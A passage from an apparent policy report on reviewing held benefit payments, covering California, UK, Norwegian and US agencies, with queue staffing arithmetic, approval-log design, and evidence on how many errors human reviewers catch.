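Both agencies ended payments when claimants did not answer, which makes their error figures hard to interpret. About 454,000 Californians never opened the email asking them to verify their identity. An impostor might ignore such an email, but so might someone who had found a job or whose benefits had run out. EDD nevertheless treated silence as a sign that it had deterred a fraudster.

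Failure to reply is better evidence in the UK case, though not proof, because a family that has emigrated may never see a letter sent to its old address. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 two months later. In January the agency had 5,600 open cases where claimants had not responded, and it presumed they had left the country. Many of the 9,300 people now classed as ineligible may therefore be in that group because they never replied. The number has fallen by about 300 since March as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

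Another case from California suggests how many entitled people give up. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims because claimants had missed a request for information, nearly always identity documents. At the time, each EDD field office had an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overruled EDD in 78% of those cases. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 78% rate can't be applied to everyone. But if only one in ten of the other 3.2 million was entitled, 320,000 people lost a benefit because they didn't appeal.

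Part of the reason may be that they could not reach anyone. When claims first surged in 2020, EDD's call centre answered less than 1% of calls. EDD then quadrupled its available call centre staff to more than 5,600, which raised the share only slightly, according to the California State Auditor (2021).

### Deadlines that limit a hold

Federal law gives a state 30 days from the application to provide SNAP, the US food benefit, to an eligible household. The limit is seven days for the poorest applicants, including households with less than $150 of income in the month and no more than $100 in cash or savings. To meet the seven-day limit, the state can postpone other proof until after the first payment, but it must first confirm who the applicant is. A hold on a new SNAP claim has to end within these limits.

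If the state misses the 30-day deadline through its own fault, it must keep working on the claim and, if the household is eligible, pay benefits from the date of application. If the household caused the delay, it normally has another 30 days to supply what is missing but loses its benefit for the first month. Backdated benefits don't cover any interest or fees the household paid while it waited.

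Unemployment insurance has a weaker limit. The federal government tracks how quickly states pay and suggests targets, but a state that misses them faces no penalty, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. During the pandemic, California made 30% to 50% of first payments more than 21 days late. In normal times, 15% to 20% of applicants faced delays.

### Money that does not come back

Agencies defend immediate holds by arguing that money paid to a fraudster is usually gone for good. There is a lot of evidence for this in California. By late December 2020, EDD had paid $10.4 billion on about 597,000 claims for which it could not confirm the claimant's identity. It had opened just over 250 criminal cases, with estimated losses of more than $30 million, about 0.3% of that sum. The California State Auditor thought it highly unlikely that EDD would recover a significant portion of the money.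 That was an early judgement rather than a measured recovery rate, but an agency would be rash to count on recovering much from impostors.

EDD normally stopped payment while it checked a claimant's identity. Early in the pandemic, it waived that stop because it mistakenly believed other safeguards would catch the same claims. It paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims without ever confirming the claimants' identities, and $490 million on 93,000 claims for which it later did. About two-thirds of the money therefore went to people EDD could not identify, although some of them may have been genuine. Keeping the stop would have delayed the $490 million paid to people whose identities were later confirmed.

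The argument is much weaker for child benefit, because each family receives so little in a month. If HMRC had given all the families four weeks' notice before suspending any payments, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants between £1.0 million and £1.7 million more, again depending on whether they had one child or two. Even if it had recovered none of that, the loss would have been less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise saved. HMRC now gives families a month's notice.

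Giving claimants notice before stopping payments would have been expensive in California. About 500,000 of the 1.1 million claimants never proved their identity. At $330 a week, paying all of them for four more weeks would have cost up to $660 million, and more with the federal supplement. The actual cost would have been lower, because some of them were genuine and others had no benefit left to draw. On the same assumptions, the hold delayed about $790 million in payments to the 600,000 legitimate claimants. Given how little the state was likely to recover, it could defend stopping payments at once, but not leaving claimants to find out from a tweet.

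### Releasing some of the money sooner

The simplest remedy is to tell the claimant, on the day a payment is held, why it was held and which document or answer would release it. HMRC moved towards this when it let suspended claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending papers. By the end of 2025 it had cleared about nine in ten of the families it now counts as eligible. But the easier test probably also let some ineligible claimants through. HMRC says the easier test is why the first rollout confirmed only 38% of matches as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. In its restarted checks, HMRC asks for travel tickets and bank statements but no longer asks for letters from a school and a doctor.

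An agency can go further by giving claimants notice before it holds their payments. California's Legislative Analyst first suggested that the Employment Development Department (EDD) could have allowed claimants three weeks to verify their identity before suspending their accounts, and later proposed 30 days. Based on the calculations for California, the right period seems to depend on how fast the money is going out and how likely the claimant is to be an impostor.

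When only part of an award is in doubt, the agency can pay the rest. If a disputed wage would cut an award from 600 to 450, the claimant is owed at least 450 whichever record is right, so the agency needs to hold only 150. This doesn't work when the doubt is about identity or residence, as in both mass holds, because the claimant is then owed either the full award or nothing.

An agency can also hold arrears while current payments continue. A genuine claimant who has waited months for arrears may have debts to clear, but can at least buy food with this week's payment. Releasing arrears all at once can give a fraudster a large sum. Most of the 77,000 unidentified claims in California received money only for backdated weeks. One person filed in August 2020, claimed to have been out of work since February and collected almost $22,000 for the weeks in between. Other safeguards stopped the later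 payments on those claims, so they are not evidence that current payments were safe.

An interim payment covers some of a household's needs before anyone has resolved the doubt about its claim. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that EDD could have made provisional payments while documents waited in its mailroom. It also suggested that EDD could base a first payment on wage records it already holds and correct the amount later. Both are proposals, so there are no results to judge them by.

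A rough calculation suggests when interim payments would be worthwhile. In the earlier example of a risk score, 10.9% of held payments were wrong. If the agency pays half of the 800 at once and recovers 30% of what it pays wrongly, it can expect to lose about 31 per case. The household saves about 17 in interest and fees, but only when the payment was right, so the average saving is about 15. On those figures, an interim payment is worthwhile only if the agency counts hardship at about twice its cash cost. The case for one is stronger when the hold is long. It is also stronger when the likely error is a wrong amount, because a claimant who is owed 700 instead of 800 can keep the whole 400.

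## Designing the approval queue

How long a claimant waits for a correct payment depends mostly on the agency's approval queue. The agency has to decide who can release the money, how many caseworkers the queue needs, which cases they open first, and what happens to a payment that nobody reviews in time. Published material from Norway's welfare agency describes a working example that uses fixed-rules software.

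### How a Norwegian claim reaches a person

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) pays a one-off grant to new mothers who have not worked enough to qualify for parental benefit. About 10,000 people apply each year, and in 2019 the grant was 83,140 kroner. *Automatisering av saksbehandling av engangsstønad*, a lecture by NAV product owner Jacobsen (2019), describes what happens when a mother applies after the birth. The software finds the child in the population register and checks the mother's right to live in Norway, her length of stay, that she applied within six months, and that NAV has not already paid her for this child. She gets an answer within two minutes, and no caseworker sees the claim.

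When the software cannot resolve a question, it stops at what NAV calls an action point and creates a task for a caseworker. Most mothers apply before the birth and send a certificate of their due date, which a caseworker has to read because the software cannot. A claim can also stop over membership of the national insurance scheme. Norway has no full register of members, so the software has to infer membership from facts such as citizenship, address and income. The caseworker resolves only that question, and the software then continues with the claim.

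A second official must approve the result if the caseworker had to assess or change the facts, or overrode the software. NAV calls this two-step control. The software sends the letter and passes the payment to the finance system only after that approval.

NAV's rule does not depend on the amount. Every mother receives the same sum for each child, so a value threshold would stop nearly all the grants or none of them. The rule treats a person's intervention as the risk, which helps guard against a caseworker's mistake or a favour to a friend. It does not guard against a faulty rule in the software, because neither official sees the claims that the software completes alone.

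Benefits that replace a wage are harder to automate. *Rettssikkerhet for personer med kombinasjonsinntekter* (2024), a study by the Norwegian research institute Fafo based on interviews with NAV staff, describes two designs. The parental benefit software stops when it needs an answer from the caseworker, then recalculates and continues until it finishes or stops again. The sick pay software collects everything it cannot settle and presents it at the end, so the caseworker sees all the unresolved issues together but must then finish the case by hand.

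Some income checks send a case to a person only if the discrepancy is more than 25%. Several caseworkers thought this threshold was too high, because a smaller discrepancy could still change a claimant's payment considerably.

NAV also publishes the code of one of its case-handling systems. In July 2025, navikt's *Pull requests*, a public list of proposed changes to that code, included an update to the data that describes an action point. Publishing the code lets outsiders check which conditions send a claim to a person, but it also lets fraudsters do so.

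### Making the payment system refuse

In Jacobsen's account, two-step control belongs to the case-handling software, and she describes no further check in the finance system. If an agency stops there, a fault in the deciding software could skip the approval along with everything else. The payment system should therefore do the refusing, in five steps:

1. The deciding software submits a proposed payment, with the payee, bank account, amount and dates. Its account can create proposals but cannot release them.
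2. The payment system applies the value threshold and risk criteria itself, marks the payment as held and creates the queue entry.
3. It locks the proposal and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters any of those details.
4. The reviewer signs off that fingerprint, using a PIN or security key that no software account holds.
5. Before release, the payment system calculates the fingerprint again. If it differs from the one the reviewer signed, or if there is no valid sign-off, the payment stays where it is.

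If the deciding software finds new information after step 3, such as a late wage report, it must submit a replacement proposal for separate sign-off because it cannot edit the locked one.

Each system should be able to add entries to the approval log but not change or delete them, and the agency should keep a copy that neither the deciding software nor its administrators can access. Otherwise, an agent that had paid the wrong person could also rewrite the record of who approved the payment.

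Requiring caseworkers to re-enter their PIN at each sign-off matters more with agents than with older software. If an agent works through a caseworker's open browser session, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the caseworker's.

Every way of sending a held payment should require the same approval. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), a reviewer normally releases a held SSI back payment by entering a code, but staff can also send the money as a one-time payment. SSA's instructions tell staff to wait for the reviewer's code before doing so. This safeguard would not depend on staff following instructions if the payment system required the code for every payment method.

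An agency can divide the work among several people even when someone needs money the same day, as SSA does with emergency payments. After a manager approves the payment, a technician enters it in one system, which sends it to a second. A cashier then checks the claimant's signed receipt, issues the debit card from the second system, and keeps the paperwork for a manager to audit.

### How many caseworkers the queue needs

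The risk score in the earlier example held 11,000 payments. If it holds that many every month and each review takes 21 minutes, the reviews take 3,850 hours a month. A caseworker with 130 hours a month for reviews can do about 370, so the agency needs about 30 caseworkers. If each review takes 4.7 minutes, the total falls to about 862 hours, and seven caseworkers can do the work. Both times come from reviews at VA. A manager has a strong incentive to believe the shorter one because it means paying 23 fewer salaries.

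Thirty people are barely enough even if the estimate of 21 minutes is right. They have 3,900 hours available, so they would be busy 98.7% of the time. Queueing theory shows why this is dangerous. For a single reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and review times that vary in the standard way, the average time from arrival to completion is:

T = s ÷ (1 − u)

The average time to complete a case, including the wait, is s/(1 − u), where s is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With 21-minute reviews, a case takes an average of 105 minutes at 80% use, three and a half hours at 90%, and 35 working hours at 99%. The reviewer works just as fast at 99%, but has almost no quiet periods in which to catch up after several cases arrive together or one takes all morning.

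A team that shares one queue copes much better with this kind of variation, because the next free person takes the next case. NAV replaced its regional queues with a national queue for each benefit, and Fafo notes that staff sickness in one region no longer has to delay claimants there. Sharing a queue doesn't help when the whole team receives too much work at once, as it would if a new data match added 5,000 payments, or 1,750 hours of work, in a single day.

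| Caseworkers | Share of time in use | Spare hours a month | Time to clear the extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% | 50 | 35 months |
| 31 | 95.5% | 180 | Nearly 10 months |
| 33 | 89.7% | 440 | 4 months |
| 36 | 82.3% | 830 | About 2 months |

With one extra caseworker, the backlog would clear more than two years sooner, because the team's spare time would rise from 50 hours a month to 180. With 29 caseworkers, the backlog would grow by about 230 cases a month. An agency should probably plan for caseworkers to be busy 85% to 90% of the time and count the quiet hours as part of the cost of holding payments.

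An agency cannot always fix an overloaded queue by hiring more caseworkers. At NAV, Norway's welfare agency, software now handles the simple claims on which new caseworkers used to learn, so beginners start with complicated ones. Some staff told the research institute Fafo that training takes longer as a result.

If the agency loses ten of its 30 caseworkers, the remaining 20 can properly review about 7,400 payments a month. The agency must then either raise its thresholds so that it holds only 7,400 payments, or keep the thresholds and shorten reviews to 14 minutes so that caseworkers can get through all 11,000.

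Suppose the 7,400 payments with the highest scores include 1,000 of the 1,200 wrong ones. Careful reviewers who check only those 7,400 and catch 60% of the wrong payments correct 600. Hurried reviewers who check 3,600 more payments see all 1,200 wrong ones, but correct more than 600 only if they catch more than 50% of them. They also delay 3,400 more correct payments, and might mistakenly refuse or cut some of them.

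Even if the two totals were equal, changing the threshold would be better because the change is visible. A named official decides on a certain date to release 3,600 more payments, and an auditor can estimate that about 200 of them are wrong. If reviewers sign faster instead, the records still show 11,000 approvals. The agency should set the rule in advance, for instance that the director must add staff or change a threshold once the queue has been above 90% utilization for two weeks. The agency cannot drop holds that the law requires, so the remaining staff review those cases first.

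### Which case to open first

Ordering cases by amount or risk is right for payments already going out, since every month of delay costs money, but it makes much less sense for held payments. The agency still has the money, so a wrong payment of 50,000 does no damage while it is held. Waiting harms the people whose payments are correct, and ordering by risk puts them last.

Risk sometimes matters when ordering the queue. Finding one forged identity early may expose 20 others before the agency pays them. Risk also matters if the agency releases payments automatically after a time limit, because caseworkers may never review the cases at the back.

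Ordering by amount can also leave small payments waiting indefinitely while larger ones keep arriving. The Social Security Administration (2024) reported in July that it had released $209.1 million of its most complex and oldest SSI back payments to roughly 81,000 people, an average of about $2,600 each. The average may hide some large sums, but many of these people would have been near the bottom of a queue ordered by amount.

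Reviewing the oldest cases first is easy to explain and treats everyone alike, but a claimant with no food should not wait behind someone with savings. However, if the agency always takes hardship cases first, it may never reach the others.

Giving each case a review-by date helps caseworkers reach hardship cases sooner without leaving other cases waiting indefinitely. The agency gives a hardship case two days and any other case ten, and caseworkers always take the case with the earliest date. An ordinary case that arrives on the 1st is due on the 11th, so it comes before a hardship case that arrives on the 10th and is due on the 12th. The agency can define hardship using facts it already has, such as the benefit's share of the household's income, and let claimants phone to report anything else.

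Caseworkers can bypass any queue order if they choose their own cases. One NAV system shows each caseworker three cases. Caseworkers are supposed to take the top one, which the system reserves for them for eight hours. The other two are there in case the caseworker knows the first claimant personally. Fafo found that this left room for picking easy cases. Several caseworkers said that colleagues in other offices did this, though none said they did it themselves.

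Output targets encourage caseworkers to pick easy cases, because one application might take ten seconds and another much longer, by one caseworker's estimate. An agency could show each caseworker only one case at a time, with a button to pass it on if they have a personal connection to it, and record each use of the button. It should also measure the team's work in expected minutes, so that a difficult case counts for more than an easy one.

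### What to show the reviewer, and when

Showing caseworkers why a payment is on hold saves time. A caseworker who knows that two wage records conflict can compare them in a few minutes. Showing the reason may also build trust. Andresen and Nygaard (2026) report in *Menneske og maskin* that NAV advisers who tried a research prototype that used AI to support needs assessments said their trust in such tools depended on transparency. Assessing needs differs from approving payments, but a caseworker who cannot see where a warning came from also has little basis for believing or doubting it.

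A reviewer who is shown only the flagged conflict may resolve it and approve the payment without noticing that the effective date is also wrong. NAV's design makes this more likely, because a caseworker settles one point and often sees only part of the case. Some of the staff Fafo interviewed worried about losing the overall picture. An agency can show the specific conflict and also ask the reviewer to confirm the amount, payee and effective date. It should leave out labels such as "suspected fraud", which give the reviewer a conclusion without helping them check anything.

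The agency also has to choose whether reviewers see the software's proposed decision before making their own. If the reviewer sees it first, the work goes faster and an obvious mistake may stand out, but the reviewer may just agree with it. If the reviewer decides first, the agency gets a second opinion and a record of every disagreement, but the reviewer may have to recalculate an award that was never in doubt.

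One compromise, suggested by NAV's action points, is for the caseworker to establish a fact, such as the due date, and for the software to apply the law to it. For a disputed wage, the screen could show the pay stub, hide the software's reading of it and ask the caseworker for the monthly figure. If the caseworker enters the figure that the software used, the award stands. If not, the software recalculates the award and shows both results. This takes little longer than checking the proposal and gives an independent answer. It will not expose an error in the calculation, so payments held because a rule is new or recently changed need a full recalculation.

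### Second signatures and batches

Requiring a second signature on all 11,000 payments would take another 30 caseworkers if each second check took as long as the first. Requiring one on only a tenth of payments would take three. How many more errors this catches depends on how carefully the second reviewer checks. If the first reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments and the second independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. If the second mostly trusts the first and catches only 20% of the rest, together they catch 68%.

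SSA requires a second person when the amount is large, while NAV requires one when a caseworker has assessed or changed something. An agency whose payments vary in size could use both triggers. NAV's is easier to overlook. For example, if SSA's second employee corrects the amount of a large back payment before releasing it, nobody else has checked the new figure. The payment should go back to the first employee or to a third employee.

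At NAV, the officials who give the second approval are often experienced caseworkers. Staff told Fafo that these officials had been crucial to quality since the move to national queues, though this is the staff's judgement, not a count of errors caught. Because they see many colleagues' work, these officials could also spot repeated mistakes, but the researchers could not tell whether NAV was collecting what the officials learned.

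Batch approval, or signing off many payments in one act, is reasonable when the payments were held for one cause that a person can check once. If a late data feed causes the agency to hold 400 pensions, reviewing each would take 140 hours, while confirming that the feed has arrived, rerunning the match and checking 20 of the results in full might take a day. The reviewer should sign a fixed list of fingerprints, and any payment that still fails the match should drop out of the batch.

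When the doubt concerns a claimant's circumstances, someone has to open that claimant's file. A caseworker who selects 50 such cases and signs them all off with one button has not made a decision on any of them. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, this would probably not count as meaningful human involvement in each claim.

### When time runs out

Every hold should have a time limit, and the agency must decide what the payment system does when that limit expires. Continuing the hold protects public money but can turn a delay into an unannounced refusal. SSA does not treat a failure to release a back payment as a formal determination, so its limits on reopening old decisions do not apply. This helps someone whose unpaid money is discovered years later, but it sets no deadline for payment, and a claimant may struggle to appeal without a formal decision.

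If held payments are released automatically after a deadline, the agency bears the consequences of delay. Stortinget's *Innst. S. nr. 215 (2008–2009)* (2009) reports that a committee of Norway's parliament considered a proposal from three members to give claimants a right to payment once the agency missed a set deadline. Such a right would give an agency a good reason to staff its queue. But an overloaded agency could end up paying claims that nobody had checked, and an impostor could benefit from replying slowly. The agency could pause the deadline while it waits for the claimant to reply, but only if it has asked for something specific that it needs.

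Escalation passes the case to a more senior official. This works only if that official has time set aside for it, as otherwise the case moves from one queue to another. The best choice depends on what is in doubt:

| What is in doubt | When the limit expires |
|---|---|
| The amount only | Release the undisputed part and escalate the rest |
| Whether the claimant qualifies | Escalate, with a decision due within a fixed number of days |
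| Identity or bank account | Keep holding, escalate the same day and contact the claimant by another route |
| Nothing, because the hold was random | Release the payment and finish the review afterwards |

The agency's time limit should fall well before any legal deadline. If a payment is released because time ran out, the log should record the expiry as the cause and name no reviewer. Otherwise the agency would count the payment as approved by a person.

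A hold on one payment should not delay another. SSA instructs staff to release the regular monthly payment first if checking a large back payment would delay it.

### The reviewer's screen and the record

*Oversikt over maskinelle kontroller i Agros Sykdomsavløsning* is a useful model for describing holds. It lists the automatic checks in the software for a Norwegian scheme that pays for relief workers when farmers are ill. For each check, it gives the condition that triggers it, the section of the screen where it appears, any outside system that supplied the data, and whether the applicant and the caseworker each see a stop, a warning or information. According to the document, automatic checks cannot cover everything in an application, so municipalities need their own procedures.

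The distinction between a stop and a warning is worth copying. If every minor oddity blocks the payment, caseworkers will get used to clearing blocks. A stop should mean that they cannot sign off on the payment until they have resolved the issue.

The reviewer's screen could begin with the claimant's name, the amount, the date the payment is due and the time left on the hold. Below that, it should show the field in doubt beside the conflicting documents, each opened at the relevant page and labeled with its source and date. The reviewer also needs a link to the whole file and the wording of the rule that caused the hold. Any summary by a language model should link to the passages it is based on.

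The reviewer should be able to approve the payment, correct it and send it for a second signature, ask the claimant a question, escalate the case or propose a refusal. Approving should take about as much effort as the other choices. The Social Security Administration (2026) requires a second official to agree before staff write off a claimant's debt, and an official who disagrees must record why. If an agency asks for reasons only when the reviewer objects, a tired reviewer can save a few minutes by agreeing.

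Approvals need only a short question, such as which document settled the doubt. The reviewer could choose from the documents they have opened. In a free-text box, reviewers would probably just write "checked and correct".

| What the log should record | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint of the payment and each later version | To show exactly what the reviewer approved |
| The rule or score that caused the hold, with its version | To find every payment affected if the rule was faulty |
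| The documents opened, and when | To show which evidence the reviewer cannot have checked |
| The reviewer's answer before and after seeing the proposal | To show whether the proposal changed their mind |
| The action, the reason and the identity of each person who signed | To explain an approval as well as a refusal |
| Any question to the claimant, and why the answer matters | To let another caseworker take over |

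A record that a reviewer opened a document is better evidence of a missed check than of a careful one, because a reviewer can open a document without reading it. The agency should tell staff how it will use these records. If it ranks staff by minutes per document, they may leave pages open while they do something else.

The last entry in the table matters most when a case passes from one caseworker to another. At NAV, a case waiting for information goes back to the shared queue, and a different caseworker may pick it up when the answer arrives. Fafo found that some caseworkers recorded their reasons for requesting a document much better than others. Staff had little chance to ask a colleague in another office directly. When they found a mistake by that colleague, they usually corrected it without saying so, partly because feedback had to go through coordinators and several feared seeming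 difficult. The queue software could automatically send the correction and the reason for it to the caseworker who made the mistake.

NAV also uses its queue to improve the software. According to Jacobsen, its developers decide what to change next by looking at where action points arise, where caseworkers get stuck and whether they override the system too often. For example, if caseworkers keep confirming the same kind of certificate without changing anything, NAV might get the due date directly from the health service and remove the hold.

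## How many errors human review finds

Few agencies publish the share of wrong payments in their queue that caseworkers correct. They usually publish the number of corrections, which depends as much on how many errors were in the queue as on how carefully the caseworkers looked.

### Yield and catch rate

The yield of a review is the number of errors found divided by the number of cases reviewed. The catch rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of errors present. In a hypothetical example, reviewers at each of two agencies check 1,000 payments and correct 20, for a yield of 2%. The first agency had 25 wrong payments, so its catch rate was 80%. The second had 200, so its catch rate was 10% and its reviewers approved 180 wrong payments.

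If reviewers never change a correct payment, the yield equals the share of reviewed payments that are wrong multiplied by the catch rate. An agency can calculate the yield from its own records, but it cannot separate those two factors without finding the errors that reviewers missed. A falling yield could therefore mean that fewer payments are wrong or that reviewers have become less careful. In the UK, 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error, and this figure is also a yield.

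Reviewers' own mistakes can inflate the number of errors they appear to find. In one version of the earlier threshold example, 2% of payments are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those and wrongly stop 0.5% of the others. They change 1.69% of the payments they see, and nearly three in ten of those changes are wrong. An agency that counted every change as an error found would also credit reviewers for the changes that harmed claimants.

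### Half of US disability awards

The largest published example of review before payment comes from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). State agencies decide whether a claimant is disabled, and SSA pays the benefit. Federal reviewers may check the state's decision before an award takes effect, a step SSA calls pre-effectuation review. Because state staff make the original decisions, the results measure how well people check other people's decisions rather than software's.

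The law requires SSA to review at least half of the awards in its disability insurance programme, which covers people with a sufficient work record. Since fiscal year 2008, the same minimum has applied to adult disability awards in SSI, the means-tested programme. SSA must also review some decisions to continue insurance benefits after a medical recheck.

In fiscal year 2024 reviewers checked 354,496 of 691,173 awards, or 51.3%, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The annual report does not explain how SSA picks individual cases, but the selection was uneven:

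| Type of award | Share reviewed | Share of reviewed awards projected to change |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance only | 44% | 1.5% |
| Insurance, for someone also involved with SSI | 72% | 2.2% |
| SSI only | 52% | 1.2% |
| All awards at the first decision | 50% | 1.5% |
| All awards after a first appeal | 62% | 2.3% |

SSA mostly reviewed a larger share of awards in the types where reviewers made changes more often, which looks like deliberate targeting. If it also targets error-prone cases within each type, the unreviewed half probably contains fewer errors than the reviewed half. The overall change rate would then probably be too high for the 337,000 unreviewed awards, and reviewing 60% of awards instead of 51% would probably find fewer errors per review.

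Reviewers returned 14,616 awards to the states for correction, a return rate of 4.1%. SSA projects that 5,707 will become denials, a change rate of 1.6%, so about 61% of the returned awards would remain awards. Corrections changed the disability start date for some of these, which saved $15.7 million. Others presumably lacked a document or an explanation.

The annual report also gives a flattering accuracy figure, with reviewers finding no deficiency in 98.3% of favourable insurance decisions. This conflicts with the 4.4% return rate for insurance awards, because the Social Security Administration (SSA) describes every returned award as deficient. The 98.3% appears to be the share of decisions that reviewers let stand. SSA worded this more carefully in its report for fiscal year 2023, which called 98.2% of the decisions "supportable". Both figures count a wrong award as correct if the reviewer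 missed the error.

SSA does not report what share of errors its reviewers catch. A change rate of 1.6% could mean that they caught 80% of the errors if 2% of the reviewed awards were wrong, but at most 20% if 8% were wrong. In 2023, reviewers checked 317,921 awards, returned 4.3% and changed 1.7%, which also leaves the catch rate unknown. The change rate fell slightly the following year, to 1.6%, but the published figures do not show why.

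### What each lasting reversal saves

Reviewers also checked 3,675 decisions to continue a benefit. Including those, SSA expects 5,732 reversals, of which 3,156 should survive all appeals. It spent about $60 million on the reviews themselves and estimates the total at $74 million with the cost of appeals. Against that, it estimates lifetime savings to federal programmes of $919 million, or about $12 for every $1 spent. The same totals give the cost and result of a typical review:

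| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of one review | $60 million ÷ 358,171 | About $168 |
| Reviews for each lasting reversal | 358,171 ÷ 3,156 | About 113 |
| Saving from each lasting reversal | $919 million ÷ 3,156 | About $290,000 |
| Reviewed cases reversed but later restored | (5,732 − 3,156) ÷ 358,171 | About 0.7% |

The review pays for itself despite such a low yield because a disability award can last for decades. One lasting reversal saves the cost of 1,700 reviews. The $12 return therefore depends on long awards at least as much as on good reviewers. An agency with SSA's costs and rate of lasting reversals would need to save about $23,000 per reversal to break even, and most one-off grants are far smaller.

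SSA projects that claimants will eventually win back 45% of the reversed cases. In these cases, a state agency approves the claim, a federal reviewer has the approval overturned before the first payment, and an appeal restores it. SSA does not report how long this takes.

The true wrongful stop rate could be higher or lower than 0.7%. An appeal can succeed on new evidence, such as a later scan, so the reviewer may have been right about the file as it stood, which would make the true rate lower. But some people who were entitled to the benefit will have been too ill or too discouraged to appeal, and SSA counts the money they lost as a saving.

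How many of the lasting reversals would have to be wrong before the whole exercise did more harm than good? Let w be that share, and count a dollar wrongly withheld from a claimant as a loss equal to a dollar rightly saved. The review breaks even when:

919 × (1 − 2w) = 74

This gives a w of about 46%. Delay is a separate harm, because about 349,000 people whose awards were unchanged also went through a review. If every lasting reversal was right, the delay would cancel the net saving only if it cost each of these people about $2,400. The benefits of SSA's review therefore exceed its harms by a wide margin, even under fairly unfavorable assumptions.

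That margin depends on SSA's own estimate of the savings, which depends on how long it assumes people would have stayed on the benefit. SSA did not leave a random group of similar awards unreviewed for comparison. The estimate also omits any effect on state staff, who may take more care because they know SSA will check half of their awards, which would make the review more valuable than estimated. But the review covers only favourable decisions, so an examiner who wants to avoid returned cases has a reason to refuse doubtful claims, unless another review checks refusals just as closely.

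### Why insurance awards bring a larger return

SSA estimates that reviews of insurance cases save $14.00 for each $1 of total cost, while reviews of awards that involve SSI alone save only $3.30. Less accurate reviewers are not the main reason for the difference.

| | Insurance cases | SSI-only awards |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 269,286 | 88,885 |
| Direct cost of one review | About $190 | About $100 |
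| Share of reviews that lead to a lasting reversal | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Saving from each lasting reversal | About $355,000 | About $51,000 |

Reviewers produced lasting reversals almost as often in SSI cases as in insurance cases, and each SSI review cost about half as much. The gap in returns comes from the value of an award. Insurance awards also lead to Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, which accounts for $293 million of the savings. Without Medicare, the return on insurance cases would be about $9. Denying someone SSI saves nothing on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and slightly raises federal costs. This is probably because some of those people still qualify for Medicaid on income alone, under rules that make the federal government pay a larger share.

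An agency that used only these ratios would move its reviewers from SSI to insurance. The ratios measure savings to the federal government and ignore delay, which probably harms people on SSI more. That further weakens the case for reviewing SSI awards and strengthens the case for checking SSI refusals, which this review does not cover.

### A random test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

SSA counts the decisions that its reviewers changed. A better test compares reviewed cases with similar ones that nobody reviewed. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide veterans' appeals of VA benefit decisions, ran such a test from 2003 to 2016 without intending to. The Board randomly picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before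 the Board issued it.

The attorneys saw a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have started with about the same share of errors. If review worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the higher court should have sent fewer of them back. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups across nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on either outcome. With so many cases, the estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the failure to find an improvement.

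Ho and colleagues argue from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. It had two goals, to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions returned to it, and they conclude that meeting the accuracy measure worked against correcting errors. If every error the attorneys record lowers the Board's published score, a team that wants the Board to score well has a reason to record only the most blatant ones.

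The Board's published accuracy score stayed high in later years. It reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose 62%, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR opinion piece by the same researchers as the study, rejects that figure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has since reported that the Board checks a random sample of drafts each month for certain types of error, which the Board itself defines, and that it had not fully assessed what causes the common ones. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article on three US agencies, describes years of halting efforts by managers to balance speed against quality.

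Veterans appeal when they lose, not when the Board awards them too much, so the study's measures would miss any wrongful grants that the attorneys prevented. The study also doesn't show that reviewers in general are useless, because these attorneys could only advise the judge, whereas SSA's reviewers send a case back for correction. Still, the study has the strongest design of the evaluations described here, and it found that skilled, full-time reviewers made no visible difference. SSA's $12 return comes from a weaker design, although its reviewers affect individual awards much more directly.

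### Fraud findings in Michigan, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, settled some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator, so software acting alone can be compared with software plus a person. The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

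| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed on re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% mentioned earlier came from a partial review of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the final 85% is the better figure. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in most of the reversed cases the person had received money they were not owed but had not intended to defraud anyone.

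The figures do not show whether investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not refer cases at random. Suppose the referred cases began with the same mix as the others, so that 85 of every 100 accusations were unfounded. If the investigators upheld all 15 sound accusations, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 unfounded ones for 44% of the upheld accusations to be wrong. They would then have caught 86% of the unfounded accusations. But suppose instead that the agency referred stronger cases, of which only 44% were unfounded. The investigators could then have reached the same 44% by upholding every accusation and catching no errors. Readers could tell these possibilities apart only if Michigan published how many accusations the investigators dropped.

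Even with an investigator, more than four in ten findings did not hold up. Court records from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* help to explain why. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how staff could make a fraud determination using the same "logic trees" as the MiDAS software. Those rules treated failure to answer a questionnaire in time as fraud, so staff who followed them correctly would reach the same wrong answer as the software.

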